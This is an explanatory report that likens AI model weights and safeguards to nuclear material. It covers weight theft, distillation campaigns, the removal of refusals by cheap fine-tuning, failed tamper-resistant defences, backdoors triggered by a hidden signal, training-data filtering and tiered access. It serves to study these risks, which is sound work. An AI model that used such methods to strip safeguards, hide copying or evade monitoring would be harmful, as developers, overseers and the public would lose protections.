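| Recall | Possible if someone finds the material | Impossible after public release |
| What else the holder needs | A weapon design, metalworking and non-nuclear parts | Chips, software and the model's architecture |
| Ageing | Half-life of 24,000 years for plutonium-239 | Other models catch up, often within a year |
| Proof of giving it up | Inspectors can weigh it and take custody | No test can show that no copy remains |

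The training costs for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND. RAND puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so a million words would cost less than $7. Someone who stole the weights would pay only to run the model, without paying to train it.

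A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND considers this harder to protect than the weights, because many engineers must know it and one of them could leave with it memorized. A thief might also work it out from the weights.

Computing power is a more serious requirement, but mainly for large-scale use. A chip shortage would limit how many copies a criminal group could run at once, but would not stop it from running one, since anyone can rent the few dozen chips that one copy may need. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a published Chinese model, on a simulated network attack. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt cost about $46, so a thousand would cost about $46,000.

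A theft of plutonium leaves a shortfall in the accounts, although measurement errors can hide it. Someone can steal model weights by copying them, which leaves the originals in place, so a later inventory won't reveal the theft. The company has to detect the copying through access records and network monitoring.

The same problem makes disarmament hard to verify. When a state gives up its plutonium, inspectors can compare the amount it hands over with the amount its reactors could have produced. That comparison can leave doubts, as it did in North Korea, but it sets an upper limit on how much the state could have kept. There is no such limit on copies of a model's weights, so inspectors could watch a company erase every disk in a data centre and still miss a copy on a drive elsewhere. Erasure would be convincing only if someone had controlled every copy since training.

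### How to guard the weights

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies. They compiled 38 ways of stealing weights in nine categories, ranging from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They found real cases of attackers using most of these methods against some digital system. With experts' help, they then scored how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company.

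Eight of the methods were probably beyond criminals and other weaker attackers, but feasible for capable states. A company that prepares only for criminals could overlook them. Experts agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers, and RAND warns that its scores for states may be too low because most state operations never become public.

The study matches each class of attacker with a security level:

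| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access records |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level attackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
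| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged the fifth level "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Part of the difficulty is that a company earns money from weights by running them for customers online, while an owner of plutonium can leave it in a vault. RAND did not think standard products and practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

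The sheer size of the weights gives some protection, much as bulk protects the plutonium in used fuel. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes. The time needed to send them out is

time = size of the weights ÷ rate of outgoing data

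Over an ordinary gigabit connection, the transfer would take about six hours. If hardware limited the connection to 100 kilobytes a second, the transfer would take 324 days. But a busy service needs more capacity than that, and a thief who could use a hundred such connections at once would need only about three days. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about limiting output. Some called it an extremely useful defence that placed little burden on customers, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

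They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some said a company could not secure its weights without cutting that number to a few dozen at most, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. Employees are a concern because the second level does not protect against insiders at all.

RAND counts at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Several developers had by then published voluntary policies that tied a model's security to its risks. RAND found that these policies lacked concrete security plans and offered its own security levels as a rough blueprint. It also cautioned that judging which level a real system meets is difficult and sometimes controversial, so a company's own claim to have reached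 a level would not be enough to establish that it had.

### Gaining ability without the weights

Distillation, which RAND lists among its 38 methods, means training one model on another's answers. The developer sends prompts to a strong model, collects the replies and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too, without access to the original weights.

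An AI company that sells answers but keeps its weights is attempting something like black-box transfer, but the answers can help the buyer make a rival product. Enrichment has no close parallel to this leak, because a power company cannot learn to build a centrifuge by studying the fuel it buys.

In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which might not look suspicious by itself. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. When Anthropic released a new model,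 MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it has since built better detection tools, tightened checks on new accounts and begun sharing technical evidence with other companies. It is also developing ways to make its models' answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

Outsiders cannot check the account records behind these claims, and Anthropic competes with the three companies and supports export controls on chips to China. OpenAI has made a similar claim, accusing DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from its models, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Fudan University, citing a Bloomberg report, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The companies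 evidently take the threat seriously, but their cooperation does not independently confirm what any Chinese developer did.

Some evidence comes from outside the companies. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* tested whether models contradicted themselves about their own identity and how closely their answers resembled other models' answers. It found strong signs of distillation in most well-known models, whether their weights were public or private. Claude, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Doubao were exceptions. Similar answers can also come from training on web pages containing another model's text, so the method cannot prove a deliberate campaign.

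The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. Some described ways to acquire the reasoning abilities of Western models and to hide signs of copying, and some of the researchers had military ties. The review is good evidence that Chinese researchers are studying distillation, but it doesn't show how much the technique has contributed to any commercial model.

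Developers disagree about how much distillation can achieve. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled answers mainly give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. On this view, Chinese companies distil because it is cheaper and easier than paying human experts, and could manage without it. But Anthropic says that DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, and that distillers also generate tasks for reinforcement learning. If so, distillation contributes to reinforcement learning too, although the company still needs its own chips for the training.

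The gap in computing power makes it natural to look for such help. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the maker of GLM-5.2, combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. On Epoch's capability index, which combines many tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, scores 150. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much computation to train as GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Distillation could explain part of this efficiency, but so could better algorithms, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

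Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, since distilling at large scale requires advanced chips. But distillation can also weaken that case, because it lets a company short of chips run part of the computation on the model seller's chips.

A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) responds that this is no longer consistently true, and gives the cyber abilities of GLM-5.1, an earlier Zhipu model, as an example.

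The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3, and tests of Kimi K3 seemed at first to support him. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models on 41 known software faults. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so in 20 cases on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyber attacks, so a data set of Claude's answers would contain few examples to learn from.

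If that is right, model safeguards on an online service protect against some distillation as well as direct misuse. But the institutes did not draw this conclusion, and the result has simpler explanations, including Moonshot's training choices. The comparison also makes the American models look somewhat more capable than ordinary users would find them, because the institutes switched off safeguards that those users would face.

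### The stock already public

Companies publish the weights of many capable models, so no one needs to steal them. Anyone can download, run and alter these "open-weight" models. AISI lists several benefits: users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs and rely on it not to change, and safety researchers can examine its weights. But once the weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and protecting individual copies becomes pointless.

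Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag by how long ago the best closed models performed equally well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such studies, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a US government estimate of the lag.

| Date | Source | Open models | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Leading models | General | 3 months on average |
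| April 2026 | CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Leading models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months would give about the same figure as CAISI's. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may not run them at full quality.

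AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer simulations. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI declined to predict whether open models would soon match two closed models whose cyber abilities had jumped in April 2026.

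Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2. In one simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so UK AISI and CAISI limited their conclusion to small, weakly defended systems the attacker already has access to.

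The lag also limits what a thief would gain. At the recent pace, someone who stole the best closed model would be roughly four to eight months ahead of anyone who waited for a comparable public one, whereas stolen plutonium keeps its value for decades. But months can matter a great deal in cyber security, and AISI describes the interval as time for defenders to prepare.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes showed where the faults were, which made the task easier than finding new ones. Firefox's developers can deliver fixes sooner, but nobody can recall the copies of GLM-5.3.

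## Is fine-tuning away model safeguards like reprocessing spent fuel?

Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals resembles reprocessing used fuel. In both cases, a supplier shares a product containing something dangerous that is hard to use, and the recipient processes the product to make it usable. Intense radiation makes the plutonium in used fuel hard to extract, and training to refuse makes any dangerous knowledge in an open-weight model hard to obtain. But fine-tuning takes far less effort. Reprocessing requires a shielded chemical plant, while in 2023 researchers removed a large model's refusals with one rented chip and less than $200.

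### Why refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

A model learns most of what it knows in pre-training. The developer then trains it to refuse dangerous requests, using examples of good answers and rewards for answers that people prefer. This changes which answers the model tends to give, but it doesn't necessarily erase the facts behind them.

Fine-tuning adjusts the same tendencies. It looks for the change in the weights that makes a set of example answers most probable:

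minimise over Δθ: −Σ log p(answerᵢ | requestᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the released weights, Δθ is the change to them, and p is the probability the altered model assigns to each example answer. The calculation is the same whether the examples teach refusal or compliance, so anyone who can change the weights can train the model to comply where its developer trained it to refuse.

### What the first experiments found

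Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, of which only Llama has public weights. The researchers collected 330 harmful requests in 11 categories taken from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses, and used GPT-4 to score how harmful each answer was. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20 and made the model comply with nearly any harmful instruction.

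Ten examples are too few to teach a model 11 kinds of harmful task, so the result is good evidence that the model already had the knowledge and that its safety training had only suppressed it.

Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened refusals, though less severely. A business could damage its model's safeguards this way while trying only to improve its customer service. Reprocessing differs in this respect because separating plutonium is always deliberate.

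In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned a model ten times larger, from the most capable open-weight family of its day. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their $200 budget covered chip rental and the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the altered one refused five. The altered model's scores on two tests of general ability rose by about one percentage point, so removing the refusals did no measurable damage. The researchers kept the altered weights, the examples and the exact method private.

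Both experiments measured whether a model would answer a harmful request, not whether the answer would work, so fluent but mistaken instructions would count as compliance.

### Newer and larger models

Removing a model's refusals still seems cheap. Nexairi Mentis' web article *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an expert tester who cut a model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5%. The work took about ten hours and less than $500 of computing, and the model appeared to keep nearly all its abilities. The account is second-hand, but its figures fit the earlier experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove when a model's weights are public. It adds that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove them, which leaves highly motivated attackers as the main concern.

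The largest models need more equipment. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, a download of about 1.56 terabytes. Lermen and colleagues say their model needs 70 to 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 would need about 20 times as much just to load. Forkast says that fine-tuning could strip the remaining model safeguards from Kimi K3, but it infers this from earlier research and does not report a test.

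Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the need for computing power and expertise limits this risk mainly to well-resourced groups. Some of them work for Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models and has an interest in the question. But they also point out that a professional team can remove the refusals and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. The difficulty of altering a large model therefore limits how many groups can do it first, but not how many people can use the result.

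### Removing refusals and adding ability

Fine-tuning can also teach a model things it could not do before. People discussing "removing safeguards" often conflate this with removing refusals, although the two take different amounts of effort and carry different risks.

Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as a capable attacker could, both by removing its refusals and by improving its dangerous abilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software and at least $1 million for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which reduced refusals to nearly zero and preserved its general abilities. They then tried to improve its abilities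 in biology and cyber attacks.

On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. A refusal and a wrong answer both score zero, so the jump does not separate the effect of removing refusals from any gain in biology knowledge. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of a web browser. At finding errors in laboratory protocols, where refusals mattered little, the model still did worse than human experts, even after training aimed at that skill.

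The original model never refused in the cyber tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Specialised training raised its score on professional-level hacking puzzles slightly, within the margin of error. No version of the model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints from the researchers. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which training on hacking did little to fix.

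The next table sets the three main experiments side by side.

| Model | Cost | Refusals | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | Under $0.20 | Complied with nearly any harmful instruction | Not the aim |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, 2023 | Under $200 | From 95% to 0.6% | General scores about one point higher |
| gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | At least $1 million, as an assumed budget | Nearly zero | Higher in biology, no clear gain in cyber attacks |

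The altered gpt-oss generally scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on OpenAI's own tests and about the same as o3 on outside biology tests. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" level of danger. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the altered model to be below "High" too.

OpenAI was assessing its own product, but the study is more credible because Wallace and colleagues are open about its limits. They acknowledge that they used small sets of training problems and simple tools, so a better-prepared attacker might get further. They also compared their altered model with unaltered rivals, which understates what an attacker could do with the rivals. And they warn that a series of releases could each add little risk but together bring open models to a dangerous level.

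That warning now matters more than the reassuring result. The study tested a 2025 model, and by October 2026 GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. The ceiling OpenAI found for gpt-oss does not show what fine-tuning could extract from a newer model. An attacker may not even need to remove safeguards to get help with cyber attacks, since Forkast reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive operations "without pushback" during an evaluation.

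Only the removal of refusals closely resembles reprocessing, which cannot recover more plutonium than the spent fuel contains. Adding ability is more like returning uranium to a reactor to make more plutonium. It takes far more work than removing refusals, and in OpenAI's experiment it produced much less. But as models improve, removing refusals becomes more dangerous by itself. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size.

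### Can developers make refusals harder to remove?

Some researchers have tried to build model safeguards that survive fine-tuning, much as nuclear planners once hoped to denature plutonium. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They began with a small Llama 3 model and trained it to produce meaningless output on subjects related to weapons. They then repeatedly simulated short fine-tuning attacks and adjusted the weights so that the attacks would fail. In simplified form, the training minimises

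a × (dangerous ability after a simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

The numbers a and b set how much each aim counts. The second term is necessary because a developer could make any model safe but useless by replacing its weights with random numbers.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related expert topics, where guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 70.5% on biosecurity, and TAR reduced this to 28.1%. After up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models with earlier defences recovered to 61–66%.

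This protection made the model less useful. Scores on unrelated subjects fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three versions that Tamirisa and colleagues built, for biological, chemical and cyber security. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

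Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that the biosecurity version was less durable than these results suggested. They ran three of the original attacks five times each, shuffling the training examples differently each time. In the original evaluation, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. In the new tests, the best run of each attack raised the score above 60%.

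An attacker needs only one success. If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of working, five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. The original study presented its main results as averages over many attacks, and such averages can make a defence look stronger than it is.

The re-examination also found side effects. The protected model often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions, and its score on school-level mathematics problems fell from 74% to about 5%. It also became more likely to follow some other harmful instructions, and its rate of harmful answers on one test rose from 4.3% to 18.8%. A second method, RepNoise, was similarly fragile. In some settings, the model it protected was about as harmful as an unprotected one after the worst of five runs.

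Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may make attacks harder. They suggest describing the defences the way manufacturers describe safes, which may be rated to resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. This is a sensible way to state a limited claim, but a delay helps less with a published model than with a nuclear programme. Each country that wants plutonium must build or find its own reprocessing plant, whereas one successful attacker can share the altered model with everyone who downloads it.

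Later tests have not reversed the finding. *TamperBench* (2026) compared 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, under nine kinds of tampering, varying the attackers' settings for each model. It found that current defences largely failed. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data instead tries to keep the knowledge from entering the weights at all. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering, so a developer cannot yet say with confidence how long any defence would last.

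### Cost, skill, equipment, visibility and waste

| | Reprocessing | Removing refusals | Adding ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A shielded plant | Under $200 for a large 2023 model | $1 million or more in OpenAI's scenario |
| Skill | Radioactive chemistry by remote control | Ordinary machine-learning skills, or none for those who download an altered copy | Specialists in training and in the dangerous subject |
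| Equipment | Thick walls, remote handling, chemical processing | One rented chip, or many for the largest models | A large number of chips for weeks |
| Visibility | Krypton-85, sometimes detectable over 100 km away | Almost none | Perhaps a large order to a cloud company |
| Waste | Intensely radioactive | None | None |
| Repetition | More used fuel for every kilogram of plutonium | Once, then free copies | Once, then free copies |

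A state that wants one significant quantity of plutonium needs to process only about 800 kg of spent fuel, so the comparison should rest on a small plant rather than a commercial one such as Japan's at Rokkasho. Even at a small plant, operators must handle intense radiation, and if 3% of the fuel becomes waste, they would have about 24 kg of it to shield and store. That waste can also give inspectors evidence of reprocessing long afterwards.

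Fine-tuning leaves no comparable trace. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, $200 buys 100 hours on one chip. The Amazon cluster described earlier uses about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, less than many electric kettles. A cloud company could see the rental in its records but would struggle to tell it from thousands of legitimate jobs. Someone who owned the chip would not appear in those records.

The larger effort would be easier to notice. At the same price, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, or nearly 700 chips running for a month. A cloud company could reasonably ask a new customer what such an order was for. Controls on computing power are therefore more useful against attempts to add dangerous abilities than against attempts to remove refusals.

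*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes verified logs of training runs, and limits on computing for customers who do not provide them. This difference in scale makes such a limit hard to set. A limit low enough to stop fine-tuning on one chip would also affect students, small companies and most academic researchers, while a higher one would catch only expensive fine-tuning.

The two also differ in what the recipient gains. Reprocessing provides a material they lacked, whereas removing refusals provides access to advice or computer code. Someone planning a biological attack would still need materials and laboratory skill, but someone attacking a computer network may need little more than the model and a target. The analogy is therefore closer for biological attacks than for cyber attacks.

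### Fine-tuning on the supplier's machines

A company can offer fine-tuning without handing over the weights. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets access to the altered model. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, they could choose only the data and how many times the model trained on it. The arrangement resembles Japan's with Britain and France, which reprocessed Japanese spent fuel in their own plants.

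The supplier can check the uploaded examples, test the altered model and monitor how the customer uses it, but none of these is as definite as measuring plutonium. In one of the 2023 experiments, ten examples with no openly harmful content made GPT-3.5 Turbo follow almost any harmful instruction. A filter that looked only for dangerous words or subjects could have let them through. Harmless data can weaken refusals too, so the supplier needs to test every altered model, including those of customers with honest intentions.

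Testing the model should reveal whether it has generally stopped refusing harmful requests, but a customer might train it to behave well until it encounters a hidden signal. Qi and colleagues expected such "backdoors" to make safety checks difficult in practice. The supplier could still detect the problem by monitoring the model in use. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the US Military Academy's counter-terrorism centre, the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what, and can restrict or withdraw it.

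This gives the supplier an advantage over the operator of a reprocessing plant in a foreign country. The host government could expel the foreign staff and keep the plant and the plutonium, whereas a customer who loses an AI account also loses the altered model. The supplier can prevent further use, but the customer keeps any answers already received, so monitoring has to work quickly.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions on publishing weights miss the main problem, because fine-tuning can also remove the refusals of closed models. The 2023 experiments proved this for a careless service, but the paper underestimates what the supplier can do after a failure. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues the opposite, that removing refusals is "far cheaper and irreversible when weights are public". The claim about cost is doubtful, since the OpenAI service charged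 less than $0.20 while the work on Llama cost up to $200, although the models and methods differed. Irreversibility is the stronger reason to treat open and closed models differently.

Some developers supervise access to a model before publishing its weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first let selected security companies test GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could still change the model or cut off a user.

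## Can dangerous capabilities be left out of, or locked inside, a shared model?

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot rely on the model refusing dangerous requests, because fine-tuning removes refusals cheaply. A developer could instead keep the dangerous knowledge out of the weights, so that recipients have nothing to recover, or keep the weights on its own machines and decide what each customer may ask for. Researchers have made the first approach work in small models, for facts about dangerous biology. Developers use the second for their most capable models, especially to prevent cyberattacks, because nobody has shown how to remove a model's hacking skill while keeping it good at programming.

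### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed public test, reported in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on the same text without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. To find those documents, they listed technical terms from 24,453 papers on such subjects. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a second program in the last phase of training to restore documents that only looked dangerous. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

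The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about expert-level biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, against 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology.

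O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with earlier defences had. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the best earlier defence but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

The attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $70 at $2 per chip-hour, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker could easily run it for longer. They put more hope in the scarcity of suitable text. The documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to prepare, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore means that an attacker has to supply the dangerous knowledge rather than recover it from the model. The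 nuclear equivalent is giving the recipient fresh fuel, which contains no plutonium to extract.

But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract in the prompt. "Circuit breaking", which trains a model to scramble its own processing of dangerous subjects, blocked these answers. But it failed, as did every other defence they tried, when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A model that can search the web might also find what the filter removed, although a person could run the same search without the model.

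### Evidence from larger developers

Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on questions about those weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the share of its knowledge that the filter removed was

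(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

The filtered model retained two-thirds of a fairly small amount of dangerous knowledge. Its scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. The experiment also showed how hard it is to define the material to remove. The classifier that was best at spotting artificial examples of harmful text made the filter worse when the researchers added it as a second check. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

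According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's documentation for a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, says the company removed harmful material before training, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". In OpenAI's worst-case tests of this model, access to a web browser accounted for part of the gain in biology, which fits what O'Brien and colleagues found about supplied text. But outsiders cannot tell how much the filter contributed without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the big companies could afford this research but say very little about how they train their models.

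There is therefore little evidence from models as large as today's best open-weight models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models learn more from each document, so the few dangerous documents that a filter misses could matter more.

### Unlearning and removable parameters

"Unlearning" methods try to erase knowledge from a trained model without training a new one. They have mostly hidden the knowledge rather than erased it. O'Brien and colleagues report that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning have consistently undone earlier attempts to make models resist tampering.

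Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to confine dangerous knowledge during training so that they could remove it afterwards. They wanted a method that would tolerate labelling errors, because filters make many. One classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the harmful documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were harmful, so a developer using it would discard more harmless documents than harmful ones.

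Their method reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject and works as follows:

1. When the model reads a document labelled as dangerous, training adjusts only the reserved parameters.
2. When it reads a document labelled as safe, training switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. When the label is uncertain, training adjusts everything as usual.
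4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

In the third step, unlabeled documents on the unwanted subject changed mainly the reserved parameters, which already dealt with that subject. Some dangerous knowledge still leaked into the rest of the model, but this leakage shrank as the researchers increased the model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

In their largest test, they trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. It lost more of that knowledge than models of the same general ability trained on filtered data, but needed about 6% more computing. They then measured how much biology text it took to restore the model to the level of an ordinary one.

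| Method | Text needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles | 92 million tokens |
| Removable parameters | 92 million tokens |

Removable parameters lasted no longer than strict filtering, but they let the model keep more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, such as medicine. However, the test model was about 11,000 times smaller than Kimi K3, and general biology is a much broader subject than weapons.

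If the method works in large models, a developer could in principle train one model, keep the complete version for vetted users and publish the version with the reserved part removed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for models that run on the developer's machines. The model would lack the dangerous knowledge, and the developer would connect it to a specialist database only for trusted customers. Either arrangement would be closer to withholding enrichment than anything developers now do, because most customers would receive a product that did not contain the dangerous part.

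### One model with two sets of model safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI currently withhold capabilities by controlling access. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the two are identical except for their model safeguards. The same day, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

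| Model and tier | Who could use it at first | What the tier restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anyone | Writing exploits (programs that attack through a flaw), testing networks by attacking them, most life-science research |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted American security and life-science organisations | Less in the user's own field |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary access | Selected organisations, then paying ChatGPT customers and developers | Advanced cyber work |
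| GPT-6 Astra, full cyber access | A small group of testers | Much less in cyber security |

The testers included the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes the staged release to everyone else.

Anthropic's classifiers check each request to Fable. If a request falls in a restricted area, an older and weaker Claude model answers it. Anthropic introduced this system in June with Fable 5 and said it affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Organisations that want Mythos must apply to a programme for their field and, by default, let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to look for misuse.

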